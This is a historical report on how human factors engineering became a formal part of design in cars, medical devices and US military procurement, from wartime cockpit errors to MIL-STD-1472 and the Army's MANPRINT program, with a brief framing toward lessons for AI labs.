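# How human factors became a required part of engineering, and what AI labs could learn from it

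## What human factors is and what a formal place in engineering means

Human factors is the study of human abilities and limits, applied to the design of equipment, software and work. Europeans often call it ergonomics, the US military calls it human engineering in its documents, and medical device makers often call it usability engineering. The field took shape around the Second World War, when psychologists studied why pilots mixed up cockpit controls. Its practitioners now work on aircraft, power stations, hospital equipment, cars and software.

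Definitions of human factors differ mostly in emphasis. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the American professional body, keeps a list of them, *Other Definitions of HF/E*. The definition it has adopted comes from the International Ergonomics Association and gives the field two aims, human well-being and overall system performance. In 1991 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist and early leader of the field, distinguished human factors, a body of knowledge about people, from human factors engineering, the use of that knowledge in design. The distinction is useful because an organization can have the knowledge and still not use it in design.

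### A gear lever that sprang back

In the early 2010s Fiat Chrysler built about 811,000 Dodge, Chrysler and Jeep vehicles with a gear lever that looked ordinary but returned to the same center position after every shift, like a joystick. In most automatic cars the lever stays where the driver puts it, so the driver can tell Park from Reverse by touch or at a glance. In these vehicles the driver had to read a letter on the knob or on the dashboard display to know which gear the car was in.

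Some drivers who believed they had selected Park got out, and the car rolled away. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2016), counts 266 crashes and 68 injuries, and notes a recent death that might be related. It also reports that the lever appeared to break several basic guidelines for vehicle controls: they should be consistent, work the way people expect, give the user little to remember, and make the operations that matter most for safety the easiest to perform.

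The cars had safeguards. Drivers could not shut off the engine with the push button unless the transmission was in Park, which the designers meant as a reminder. But the engine idled quietly, and many drivers did not notice it was still running. Chimes and warning messages also came on when the driver's door opened, but Fiat Chrysler conceded that the safeguards had not stopped some people from getting out.

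Researchers can measure how people expect controls to work. *Control-Display Relationships on the Four-Burner Range* (1978) asked 222 people which knob on a kitchen stove should work which burner, and 98% expected the left knobs to control the left burners and the right knobs the right ones. The most common arrangement among 49 models on sale did not match that expectation, and none of the respondents had chosen it.

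### Operator error and use error

In a chronology for NHTSA, however, Fiat Chrysler's American company wrote that nobody had found a mechanical or electronic defect in the lever itself (FCA US, 2018). It attributed the rollaways to "the driver's decision to exit the vehicle" with the engine running, without confirming that the vehicle was in Park and without setting the parking brake as the documentation directed.

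All of that may be true, but if an investigator names the operator as the cause, the obvious remedies are to warn, retrain or discipline operators. In May 2016 the company sent owners a letter, with a reference card enclosed, telling them to always check for the letter "P" before getting out. This was a stopgap until the permanent remedy was ready. That remedy, which also protects drivers who threw the letter away, was software that puts the car in Park by itself, for example when the car is barely moving, the driver's belt is off, the door is open and nobody is pressing the brake.

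Human factors specialists prefer the term "use error" because it keeps the second kind of remedy in view. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives a definition in FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that meets four conditions:

- it differed from what the manufacturer expected;
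- it led to a result the user did not expect;
- device failure was not the only cause;
- it did or could cause harm.

The FDA's definition of "use error" does not assign blame. The trade magazine Today's Medical Developments dates the term to 1995 and describes it as shifting responsibility from the user to the device, which goes further than the FDA's wording. The FDA also excludes "abnormal use", meaning reckless use or sabotage that no reasonable interface design could prevent.

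European device rules have made the same change of term. Pelayo, Marcilly and Bellandi (2021), in *Human factors engineering for medical devices*, describe it as a change of mindset, since it makes the designer's choices a possible cause of injury. The older phrase survives in the US rules on reporting device injuries. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists "user error" and "improper or inadequate design" as separate items, but the list is meant to widen reporting, so a manufacturer cannot leave out an injury on the ground that the user made a mistake.

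Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether the label changes the remedy. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) read 300 investigations of very serious incidents in Australian public health services. Of the contributing factors in those reports, 47% concerned people. The researchers graded every recommendation on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Training counts as weak because it depends on people changing their behavior, a standard communication tool counts as medium, and an engineering control, such as software that blocks an unauthorized change, counts as strong. They rated 43% of the recommendations weak and 51% medium, which leaves about 6% strong. A review of studies from several countries, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, put the strong share below 7%. The link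 between finding and remedy is clearest in Hong Kong, where, according to *Our first review*, panels that named staff behavior as a root cause generally proposed to re-educate the staff involved, raise their awareness or discuss the incident at a department meeting.

The 47% figure needs careful interpretation because the "people" category in the Australian study also includes the patient's own condition and communication within the team. The grades reflect how well a type of remedy should work. Bowditch and colleagues did not follow the recommendations to see which ones prevented harm.

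A second Fiat Chrysler case concerned about 1.3 million pickup trucks and SUVs with a rotary gear dial. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports no evidence that a design or manufacturing defect caused the rollaways. After the company added software that secures the vehicle when a driver tries to leave without reaching Park, rollaways became less frequent, and the remaining rate was similar to that of other vehicles. The remedy worked even though no one had settled who was at fault for the rollaways.

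A search for causes has to stop somewhere and, according to *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on errors caused by bad design, it typically stops at the operator. Machine records are part of the reason. If a machine mishandles a user's attempt to correct a mistake, its log will show the wrong value as if the user had asked for it.

### Statutes, regulations, guidance, standards and contracts

Good advice about design has existed for a long time, but whether anyone can make a company follow it depends on the kind of document it appears in.

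| Text | Who writes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Courts, and any agency or private party that the statute empowers |
| Regulation | An agency, using powers from a statute | The agency, through inspections, refusals and penalties, with the courts behind it |
| Guidance | An agency | Nobody directly; the agency can enforce only the statute or regulation behind it |
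| Technical standard | A committee of experts at a standards body | Nobody, until a law, a regulator or a buyer adopts it |
| Contract clause | The buyer and the seller | The buyer, who can refuse delivery, withhold payment or sue |

In practice these texts rely on one another. The FDA's 2016 document is guidance, and the agency says that "should" in it marks a recommendation, not a legal duty. A company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, an FDA webinar on the guidance, Hoste, Feng and Wiyor traced the agency's authority over human factors to a clause in the design controls, the binding US rules that require a manufacturer to document user needs, design to them and test the result. The guidance also takes its definition of risk from ISO 14971, a technical standard.

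The FDA still distinguishes recommendations from requirements. In May 2026 it finished another guidance document on the human factors information that companies should submit before marketing a device. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that recommendations in its texts on particular devices "should" be followed and requirements "must" be.

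In Europe, an EU regulation sets the requirements for medical devices, and a harmonized standard, EN 62366, describes a process for meeting the ones on usability. A manufacturer that follows the process is presumed to meet the usability requirements. Notified bodies, which are organizations authorized by national governments, then check compliance before a device can carry the CE mark and go on sale.

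NHTSA had much less to work with on the gear lever. The guidelines it cited were a 1995 government research report on driver information systems, with the word "preliminary" in the title, and no one could have fined Fiat Chrysler for ignoring them. The investigators' authority came from a statute that requires car makers to recall vehicles with safety defects, and they used the guidelines to argue that the lever was such a defect.

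### Four tests of a formal place

Human factors has a formal place in an industry when it passes four tests.

1. **Binding text.** A statute, regulation or contract clause requires the work, or makes a standard that requires it compulsory. Guidance alone fails, and so does a company policy that nobody outside the company can enforce.
2. **Named staff.** Identifiable people with the right training do the work or judge it, at the manufacturer, the regulator or the buyer.
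3. **Required evidence.** The developer has to show results in a stated form, such as a validation test, in which representative users perform critical tasks with the finished product under realistic conditions.
4. **Power to delay.** If the evidence is missing or bad, the product waits. The point at which it waits is a release gate.

A discipline can easily pass one of these tests and fail the others. A company with a well-funded human factors laboratory has named staff but nothing else if its product managers are free to ignore the laboratory's reports. In the gear lever case, the American car industry had both published guidelines and a regulator able to apply them intelligently. But US car makers certify their own vehicles and don't need government approval before selling them, so NHTSA's analysis came after people had bought the cars.

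European medical devices come close to passing all four but fall short on staff. Pelayo and colleagues report that knowledge of human factors varies markedly among notified bodies, and that small manufacturers, which make up most of the industry, often lack the skills. Some think they have done the human factors work when they have only done the general risk analysis. The FDA, by contrast, has a dedicated human factors team that manufacturers can write to, at an address listed on the agency's page *Human Factors and Medical Devices*.

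### Levers, and how to tell whether one worked

A lever is a force that makes an organization adopt a practice. This report considers five possible levers: accidents, regulation, purchase contracts, lawsuits, and pressure from the human factors profession itself. They overlap because one may lead to another. For example, an accident may lead to a regulation that then compels manufacturers day to day, in which case both are partly responsible.

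The profession has tried persuasion. Hancock's *The Human Face of Technology* collects speeches by presidents of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. In 1978 Richard Pew coached colleagues to answer the stock objections to their work, and in 1996 Hal Hendrick told them that "good ergonomics is good economics". If managers had widely believed Hendrick, the profession would hardly have needed the other levers. The sociologist Charles Perrow traced managers' neglect of human factors to the way organizations are structured.

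To judge whether something caused a change, we can look at the timing, the reasons given in official documents, and what happened where the supposed cause was absent. Each kind of evidence can mislead, as the gear lever shows.

NHTSA's investigation cannot have caused the redesign of the Charger and 300 sedans. According to FCA US, the last of these cars with the spring-back lever left the factory in November 2014, and NHTSA's notice of investigation arrived in August 2015. Customer complaints are a likelier cause, since NHTSA found that they had reached the company soon after the cars went on sale. NHTSA is much more likely to have prompted the automatic Park software, which came after months of meetings between the company and the regulator.

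A document's stated reasons for a new rule are useful when they tie the rule to a particular accident or finding, but they need to be weighed against the author's interests. A manufacturer facing lawsuits, for example, has reason to choose its words carefully. In their accounts of the same recall, the company cited operator error, while the regulator cited a design that broke the guidelines.

The most telling evidence comes from cases where the supposed cause was absent, but these are the hardest to find. If a practice spreads just as fast where no regulator asked for it, the regulator was probably not the cause. Fiat Chrysler added protective software for its rotary dial although NHTSA never established a defect. But NHTSA had an investigation open on those vehicles for seven years, so this is not a case without regulatory pressure. At most, it suggests that a company may act without a formal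 finding against it.

The same tests and levers can be applied to AI. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Human-AI interaction research studies how people use, rely on and oversee AI systems, how those systems affect people, and how design changes all of this. The field covers more than screens and buttons. The FDA counts all the information a device gives its user as part of the user interface, and by that definition a chatbot's interface includes every answer it writes.

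## Wartime cockpit errors and the first human factors laboratories

American military pilots in the Second World War had a problem much like the one with Fiat Chrysler's gear lever. After landing, they often retracted the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps, the hinged panels on the wings that let an aircraft fly slowly. Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist at Wright Field, the Army Air Forces' engineering center in Ohio, was assigned to find out why. He had joined the Aero Medical Laboratory there in 1942, while still a graduate student, according to an obituary from the Association for Psychological Science.

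### The wheel and the wedge

Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, dates the investigation to 1943. The mistake, pulling up the wheels after landing, was common in the P-47, a fighter, and in the B-17 and B-25 bombers, where the wheel and flap controls sat side by side. Most were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47, a transport, the two controls were apart and worked quite differently, and Roscoe writes that its copilots never made the mistake.

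The C-47 provides evidence for this explanation. If carelessness or poor training had been the whole cause, C-47 crews should have made the mistake too, since they came from the same air force. But the C-47's controls differed from the others in both the distance between them and the way they moved, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered more.

The wartime remedy copied neither feature. The military used shape coding instead of rearranging cockpits. It put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control, so that a pilot could tell the controls apart by touch. Roscoe says the two shapes became standard worldwide after the war.

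Roscoe says the errors stopped in the modified planes, but he gives no figures. His history rests largely on recollection and letters, and he spent the war as a transport pilot, not at Wright Field. Walter Grether, who arrived at Wright Field in August 1945 and later ran its psychology group, was more cautious. In a history that Green, Self and Ellifritt (1995) reprinted in *50 Years of Human Engineering*, Grether wrote that shape coding and putting the main controls in the same place in every cockpit had together "largely eliminated" wrong-control errors in later aircraft, but he gave no figures either.

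The diagnosis is well supported, and it's very likely that the knobs helped. But the claim that the errors stopped comes from a colleague who wrote half a century later and gave no count of errors from before or after the change. The wider problem outlived the war. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a US aviation regulator, published *Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error* in 1967, more than twenty years after the first rubber-tired knob.

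### What pilots told Fitts and Jones

After Chapanis had explained one mistake, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, two psychologists who came to the Aero Medical Laboratory at the end of the war, set out to learn what other mistakes pilots were making. Accident records attributed about 75% of major accidents to pilot error, Grether recalled, but in most cases nobody had been able to ask the pilot exactly what went wrong. Fitts and Jones therefore decided to ask living pilots about their mistakes.

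They reported the results in 1947. One report covered 460 errors in operating controls. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022), they collected these through interviews and written reports. Another, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covered 270 errors in reading instruments and understanding signals.

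For the instrument study, the researchers interviewed 50 pilots individually, giving them the questions a day or so ahead and recording their answers on a wire recorder. They interviewed another 50 in groups of five to ten, and received 524 completed forms from serving and former pilots. They asked each person to describe in detail one error that he had made or had watched someone else make. They accepted only first-hand accounts and kept them anonymous.

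Pilots also told stories about controls. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) includes one about a flight engineer on a B-29 bomber. He sat facing the tail, so engine number one was on his right, but its control was on his left. When that engine gave trouble, he hurriedly pulled the control for engine number four, and for a while the crew had only two working engines.

Fitts and Jones sorted the 270 instrument errors by the kind of difficulty the pilot had met.

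| Type of error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument whose scale takes several turns | Reading the altimeter wrong by 1,000 feet | 18% |
| Reversing an indication | Steepening a bank while trying to level the wings | 17% |
| Misunderstanding a signal | Confusing two hand signals | 14% |
| Poor legibility | Dim lighting, dirt or worn markings | 14% |
| Mistaking one instrument for another | Confusing the manifold pressure gauge with the tachometer | 13% |
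| Relying on an instrument that is not working | Following a failed flight indicator | 9% |
| Misreading a scale | Reading between the numbered marks wrongly | 6% |
| Illusions | Trusting bodily sensations over the instruments | 5% |
| Forgetting to look | Not checking the fuel gauge before takeoff | 4% |

The altimeter caused the most trouble. It had to cover about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, or 2,000 steps, on a dial less than three inches across. Its designers used three pointers, and pilots had to combine the readings into a single number. Thirty-six pilots described an error of exactly 1,000 feet, and usually the pilot believed he was higher than he was. In one case a B-29 hit the ground short of the runway at night, bounced, and kept flying only because it had come down in an open field.

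Chapanis's wheel-shaped knob does not help a copilot who mistakenly thinks the pilot has asked for the landing gear to be retracted. Two entries under "signals" involve this kind of misunderstanding. In six accounts, somebody saw an arm reaching for a control and took it as the signal to retract the landing gear. In five more, somebody confused hand signals, for example "raise flaps" with "retract landing gear".

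The table shows shares of the stories that pilots told. It doesn't show how often pilots misread an altimeter, because nobody counted the times they read it correctly. The altimeter may head the list partly because pilots looked at it so much. The researchers' comparison of day and night flights has the same problem. Of the 220 accounts that gave a time of day, 80 came from night flights. Since most flying took place by day, the researchers concluded that errors were somewhat more likely at night. That is plausible, but they had no count of night hours to check it against.

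The forms also captured only errors that people remembered. Only 187 of the 524 forms described an instrument error, a much smaller share than for the question about controls. Fitts and Jones recognized that pilots might have made fewer mistakes with instruments, or might have been less likely to notice or remember them. Pilots killed by their mistakes could not fill in a form, although a witness sometimes could.

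The study was based on the assumption that design caused many so-called pilot errors, and it did not test that assumption. A list of mistakes cannot show how many of them a better dial would have prevented. The accounts do count against one other explanation, inexperience. Of those that gave the person's role, more than half concerned someone flying as first pilot, and about a fifth concerned cadets.

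Fitts accepted this limit. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (1949), he classed the method as a survey technique for finding and defining problems, which experiments would then have to study. The categories have lasted fairly well for that purpose. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) used adapted versions of the questions to survey people about cars and computers, and found that the categories for control errors carried over better than those for instruments.

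To follow up on the altimeter stories, Grether compared nine ways of showing altitude, testing both pilots and college students. The standard three-pointer dial was slow to read and produced a high percentage of errors. A display with a single pointer for the hundreds of feet and a counter for the thousands produced almost none.

### Laboratories, a textbook and the "Interiors Group"

By then, psychologists in Britain and the United States had set up groups to study equipment design. The British were first. From 1939, a group at Cambridge University under Frederic Bartlett worked on the design of equipment for aircraft and armored forces. In the United States, Army Air Forces headquarters ordered a psychological research facility for this purpose at Wright Field on 29 May 1945. The facility's Psychology Branch existed on paper from 1 July, and its staff began to arrive in August, which Roscoe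 gives as its founding date.

Roscoe counts 21 officers, 25 enlisted men and 10 civilians on its staff in the first year, but fewer worked there at any one time. A list in Fitts's 1947 volume, with about the same total, includes everyone who served there over 13 months, and many stayed for only a few. The staff ran practical experiments. In one, 34 pilots read dials while riding a centrifuge, and made significantly more errors at three times the force of gravity than at one and a half times.

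The Navy set up groups at its research laboratory in Washington, its Special Devices Center on Long Island and its electronics laboratory in San Diego, where Arnold Small was the chief. Two university programs, Alexander Williams's laboratory at Illinois and Chapanis's work at Johns Hopkins, opened on 1 January 1946. Fitts opened another at Ohio State in 1949. The military paid for much of this research, including through a Navy contract with Illinois that ran for 20 years.

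In the spring of 1947 the Johns Hopkins group lectured to engineering officers at the Naval Postgraduate School. In *Lectures on Men and Machines*, Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) complained that their field had no textbooks and that they had trouble explaining themselves to their "potential customers, the design engineers". One of their examples was a plotting table on which sailors worked out the course and speed of an air raid. Film showed the sailors using only their right hands. A special ruler let them use the left hand too and cut the average time from 12 seconds to 7.1.

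Chapanis also had a mathematical argument that might appeal to engineers. If the errors of the person and the machine are independent, their squares add:

total error² = machine error² + human error²

In Fitts's 1949 illustration, the machine contributes an error of 10 and its operators an error of 50, for a total of about 51. A perfect machine would lower the total to 50, a 2% improvement, while halving the human error would lower it to about 27. In such a system, an engineer would do better to reduce human error than to keep refining the hardware.

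In 1949 Chapanis, Garner and Morgan published the textbook the field had lacked, *Applied Experimental Psychology*. Hughes Aircraft recruited Roscoe in 1952 to organize a cockpit research group, and from 1953 several other aircraft and electronics firms hired psychologists, though few of them had trained in equipment design. Some companies created human factors groups, while others put the psychologists in the "Interiors Group", which handled seating, galleys, carpeting and restrooms as well as cockpit layout. That placement made some sense because of the cockpit work, but it suggests that managers weren't sure what kind of specialist they had hired.

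Hywel Murrell and other specialists founded the Ergonomics Research Society in Britain in 1949. Their American counterparts founded the Human Factors Society, now the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1957. Both societies came after the laboratories and could do little more than persuade.

### Advice that engineers could refuse

The altimeter shows how little power the laboratories had to make engineers act on their findings. Grether recommended the new display, and researchers elsewhere confirmed his results, but the engineers in charge of altimeters kept the three-pointer design because it was mechanically reliable. They changed it about 20 years later, according to Grether because air traffic control needed an instrument that could radio the aircraft's altitude to the ground. This is only Grether's account, and reliability is a serious consideration in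 an altimeter. Even so, the Air Force had evidence of a dangerous fault and a tested remedy, and no one was required to act on them.

Other findings also went unused. An experiment on the B-29's gun sight showed that one set of redesigned hand controls was clearly better than the original, but nobody tried to install it, because the aircraft seemed unlikely to see more combat. Several studies found that pilots did better with an artificial horizon on which the aircraft symbol moved than with the usual kind, on which the horizon moved, but the engineers never seriously considered switching. Grether later thought they were probably right, which suggests that a laboratory with a veto would have made some mistakes. His reason was that the later standard instrument, a stabilized sphere, could show every possible attitude of the aircraft, and the psychologists' version could not.

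The Psychology Branch did research, coordinated university projects and advised the other laboratories at Wright Field, which designed the equipment, but it had no veto over their designs. The 1947 instrument report went to aircraft makers, airlines and the civil aviation authorities, but its only formal recommendations were that other military offices review the findings and comment.

In the late 1950s, human factors met only one of the four tests of a formal place, which was having named staff. The military laboratories and some manufacturers had trained people, but no one was required to produce evidence that pilots could use a cockpit safely, and aircraft could go ahead without it.

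The May 1945 order required the Air Materiel Command to create a laboratory, but it required nothing of designers. The standard positions and shapes for cockpit controls came closer to requiring human factors work because they fixed part of the design, but a manufacturer could meet them without studying pilots. Roscoe's history of the period mentions no regulation or contract clause that required such study. A memoir could easily omit one, but Roscoe worked for a military contractor through most of the 1950s and would have had to comply with any such requirement.

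Research staff also had little job security. During the 1950s the Air Force Personnel and Training Research Center grew into a large organization with laboratories at nine bases, but in 1958 the Air Force dismantled it. Most of its psychologists went back to universities, and others found civilian research posts. The center worked mainly on choosing and training people, so its closure hurt equipment design less than its size might suggest, and the Wright Field group survived. But the Air Force closed the center only a year after a committee led by Fitts had reported to it on its human factors mission, and the closure showed how quickly a military service could shed expertise that no rule required it to keep.

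The Air Force had power over manufacturers because it bought their aircraft. Its wartime predecessor had issued a specification for the stability and control of airplanes in April 1945, and the Air Force could have made human factors work a condition of purchase in the same way. But the general military standard for human factors work, MIL-STD-1472, came later.

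## How the US military wrote human factors into its contracts

The US military's first general human factors requirements covered missiles, not the aircraft that Chapanis and Fitts had studied. On 1 August 1957 the Air Force's ballistic missile organization issued human engineering design standards for missile equipment, for use in more than one contract. Over the next eleven years the services merged this document and several like it into MIL-STD-1472, which is still the military's main text on designing equipment to suit its users.

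### From missile documents to a common standard

*Human Engineering Design Criteria* (Chaikin, 1978) reconstructed the sequence from the old editions. Gerald Chaikin worked at the Army's Human Engineering Laboratory and had helped draft the common standard, so he knew the documents well but was not a detached observer.

The Air Force reissued its missile document in November 1959 as a military standard, MIL-STD-803, for the ground equipment that supports aircraft, missiles and space systems. The Army began with criteria for a single missile, the Pershing, and by January 1964 had its own military standard, MIL-STD-1248. The Navy never wrote a general standard, but designers of other equipment widely used its two very detailed volumes on the Fleet Ballistic Missile.

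Later editions replaced adjectives with numbers. The Air Force had once asked for "sufficient" clearance around indicator lights, but its 1964 edition specified at least three-quarters of an inch, which an inspector can check with a ruler.

By then a company that worked for both services had two overlapping sets of rules to follow. For example, the Army wanted handles on assemblies weighing more than ten pounds, while the Air Force wanted handles or some other means of grasping on every unit designed to be removed and replaced. In October 1965 Chaikin and a colleague finished a study for the Department of Defense that proposed merging the standards. After the services and industry commented, the merged standard, MIL-STD-1472, came out on 9 February 1968. It covered all military systems, equipment and facilities. It contained little new research, and 39 of the 51 source documents it cited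 came from the earlier standards.

Many of its numbers had little support. Chaikin traced much of the material on controls to a 1956 guide that warned, in capital letters, that most of its values came from its authors' own judgment and observation. The guide offered the values as general guidance, but the standards copied them closely and made them requirements. Chaikin thought the values had held up well in use, but that inspectors should remember where they came from. He argued that if the standard allows a control to need 30 pounds of force and the control needs 31, it makes sense to accept it.

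Chaikin's history mentions no accident or count of failures behind any of these editions. In *User's Guide for the Design Sections of MIL-H-46855*, which Boeing prepared for the Navy, English (1980) attributed the requirements to practical needs: crews had to work quickly and accurately enough for a weapon to perform as specified, they had to survive, and the services wanted to avoid needing many highly trained people. A buyer that will operate and repair its purchases for decades has reason to care about these needs even without an accident.

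### Following one number from contract to inspection

MIL-STD-1472 set requirements for the equipment itself. A companion document from 1966, MIL-H-46855, required the contractor to analyze the users' tasks, apply human factors criteria to the design, and test the result. The Navy usually cited both in a contract.

For example, the 1974 edition of MIL-STD-1472 required a display to face the operator squarely where feasible, and never at less than 45 degrees to the normal line of sight. Under the procedure in English's guide, the 45-degree limit would pass through the stages of a purchase as follows.

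1. **Request for proposals.** A Navy human factors specialist writes a human engineering paragraph into the system specification. The typical wording makes both documents apply to the whole system.
2. **Deliverables.** The Navy chooses from a set of standard report descriptions. One of them obliges the contractor to describe the crew station, give reasons for its layout and justify any departure from MIL-STD-1472.
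3. **Drawings.** The contractor's specialist photocopies pages of the standard and adds columns for "complies", "does not comply" and "not applicable". With a scale rule and a plastic manikin, the specialist checks the panel drawing, then signs it off or takes it back to the designer.
4. **Mockup.** The contractor may build a full-size model, at first from foam-filled cardboard with the drawings glued on, and people act out the operator's tasks in it.
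5. **Hardware.** The specialist goes through the checklist again on the first production unit, using instruments such as an inclinometer, which measures angles. A Navy specialist repeats the check on selected items.
6. **Deviation.** If the dial sits at 40 degrees and the contractor's specialist judges that this will do little harm, the contractor asks for permission to leave it there, and the Navy approves or refuses.

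English noted that, in practice, experienced specialists might check a drawing from memory and focus on the criteria they thought mattered most.

English also gave two reasons for putting all this in the contract. First, research had found that design engineers gave more weight to the operator when the procurement specification mentioned one. Second, a contractor would not ordinarily include human factors work that the customer had not requested, because the extra cost would make its bid uncompetitive. A company that cared about users could lose the contract to one that didn't, unless the buyer asked every bidder for the same work.

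On paper, the arrangement met all four tests of a formal place. The contract was binding, both sides had specialists, the contractor had to submit reports and completed checklists, and the Navy could refuse a design that failed. But English warned that specifications are "not self-enforcing" and that a Navy specialist had to monitor the contractor throughout development. The process for approving deviations was unclear on both sides, and by one estimate the paperwork cost $50,000 per request. Some requests were almost inevitable because the government required contractors to use standard parts, many of which did not meet its own standard.

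The checklist also had a more basic weakness. It recorded whether each item passed, but it did not rank the failures or show the combined effect of many small ones.

### Why the standard was not enough

The Army paid a consultancy to review the parts of the standard on controls and displays. In *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Modern Control/Display Components and Standard Parts*, Woodson and Coburn (1980) called the standard's data on human strength "highly suspect". Most of the force limits seemed to be estimates based on existing hardware, and the standard lacked comparable limits for women. Other military standards contradicted it, especially on controls. Woodson and Coburn also found its index adequate for a human factors specialist but much less so for the ordinary engineer who drew the panel.

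A better edition could fix most of those problems, but in January 1981 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found a larger one. *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design* describes a tank hatch too small for a soldier in winter clothing and a handheld missile that startled the person firing it, who then missed.

GAO's staff chose weapons already known to have problems, visited the units that used them, and traced the problems to decisions made during development. This is a reasonable way to find causes, but it cannot show how common the problems were, because the staff did not examine a comparable group of weapons that worked well.

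The report's best-known claim, that human error may cause more than half of weapon system failures, has weak support. GAO conceded that the military's failure records could not give an accurate figure. It relied on interviews and two unnamed studies, one by the Defense Department and one by a contractor. Both studies put the share at "at least 50 percent", and GAO changed this to "over 50 percent" in its conclusions. GAO also counted inadequate support, tools, equipment and environment as one of the main types of human error, though many people would call that a design fault.

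Still, the true share of failures caused by human error may well have been higher than the records suggested. Accident investigators tend to blame the operator and look no further, but according to GAO, military repair records had the opposite bias. A broken part is easy to report, so the services usually blamed unreliable hardware even when someone's mistake had broken it.

GAO's findings about testing have better support, because they came from the services' own test organizations. These organizations told GAO they could often test human performance only if it did not interfere with other tests. Early trials usually relied on the contractor's engineers and technicians, who were often more skilled than the soldiers who would get the equipment. Program managers had to meet targets for cost, schedule and technical performance, and the benefits of designing for users were hard to quantify.

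GAO also objected that the human factors standards dealt almost entirely with physical traits such as reach and eyesight. They had little on skill or fatigue, and designers could not learn from them what sort of recruit would be using the weapon in ten years. The Defense Department agreed with the findings.

### General Thurman's four weapons

General Maxwell Thurman, then the Army's head of personnel and later its vice chief of staff, wanted to know how particular weapons had become so hard to use. He ordered what he called "reverse engineering", in which researchers would work back from a finished weapon through its development. *Reverse Engineering* (Promisel, Hartel and colleagues, 1985) covers the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, a rocket launcher, the Black Hawk helicopter and the fault-finding equipment of the M1 tank.

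When the Army tested the Black Hawk helicopter, its scoring rules allowed it to leave out failures that soldiers had caused, even though it would have to deal with such failures in service. The Army had asked for an average of four hours between system failures. In a 1979 trial, the helicopter averaged 3.32 hours if soldier-caused failures were left out and 2.32 hours if they were counted. Counting them also reduced the average time between aborted missions from about 30 hours to about 18. Promisel and colleagues concluded that the Black Hawk met its hardware specifications when human-caused failures were omitted, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 3.32 hours.

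The Stinger's requirements called for a weapon that one person could carry, but never defined what that meant. They also set a maximum weight of 30 pounds, which discouraged designers from considering equipment that might have made aiming easier. Many soldiers assigned to the weapon had low scores on the Army's aptitude tests, and they could not hit targets as reliably as required.

A designer could follow MIL-STD-1472 fully and still produce this result, because the standard did not determine who would operate the missile. Promisel and colleagues traced the problems to the early concept stage, when the Army defined a weapon as hardware and left its crew, mechanics and training for later. They had no successful weapon for comparison, and they worked for an Army institute that specialized in these subjects, so their diagnosis favored their own field. But the Army's own test data supported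 much of it.

### MANPRINT and the choice of a contractor

In 1984 the Army named its response to these problems MANPRINT, short for Manpower and Personnel Integration. The program required the Army to consider equipment and personnel together from the start. The Army called the program's subjects domains, and Thurman's studies had examined four of them.

| Domain | Question | What the studies found |
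|---|---|---|
| Human factors engineering | Does the equipment suit its users? | The M1's test set was so unwieldy that it discouraged mechanics from using it |
| Manpower | How many people does it need? | Planners had underestimated the number of Black Hawk repairers by between 21% and 600% at different times |
| Personnel | What abilities must they have? | Stinger gunners with low aptitude scores could not reach the required accuracy |
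| Training | Can they learn the job in time? | The Black Hawk entered service in 1979, but its first flight simulators were not due until 1986 |

The other domains were system safety, health hazards and, later, soldier survivability.

The Army applied MANPRINT most fully to the Comanche, a light helicopter for armed reconnaissance. Harold Booher, who had published a book on MANPRINT, described its effect on the competition between contractors in *Human Factors Integration* (1997), a report he wrote under contract for the Army Research Laboratory. In earlier competitions, evaluators had scattered the MANPRINT subjects among other headings. For the Comanche, MANPRINT and training had their own heading, worth 17.5% of the score, the same as reliability and logistics. Together the two headings counted for 35%, as much as the technical design. The Army announced the weights before bidding, so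 companies knew that a poor plan for the crew could lose them the contract.

Human factors evidence also influenced how many seats the aircraft had. The Army had hoped that one person could fly it. A computer model of the crew's workload predicted 263 overloads for a single pilot without automation and 43 for a crew of two. With automation, it still predicted overloads at ten points for a single pilot, but none for a crew of two. These predictions came early enough to change the design, and the Army chose two seats, although it expected this to add 12% to maintenance work.

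The Army also placed soldiers with pilot and maintenance experience at the contractor's plant. In one case, according to Booher, the company and the Army approved a rotor change in 30 days that would normally have taken a year.

The contract could not ensure every useful improvement. The Boeing-Sikorsky team had a rotor blade that met the government's specification, but its MANPRINT and logistics staff thought the blade would be hard to maintain and transport. The team was still competing for the contract and did not want to pay for work that nobody required. The redesign, which took 395 hours of work, depended on the staff's willingness to keep arguing for it.

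### The savings claimed for the Comanche

Booher reported that MANPRINT would avoid $3.29 billion in costs on the Comanche: $2.67 billion in manpower, $440 million in personnel and training, and $180 million in safety and related areas. He also reported 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries avoided over 20 years. The figures came from a January 1995 report by a contractor, The Analytic Sciences Corporation, which used records kept by Boeing-Sikorsky and the Army's Comanche office. All of these parties had some interest in high estimates.

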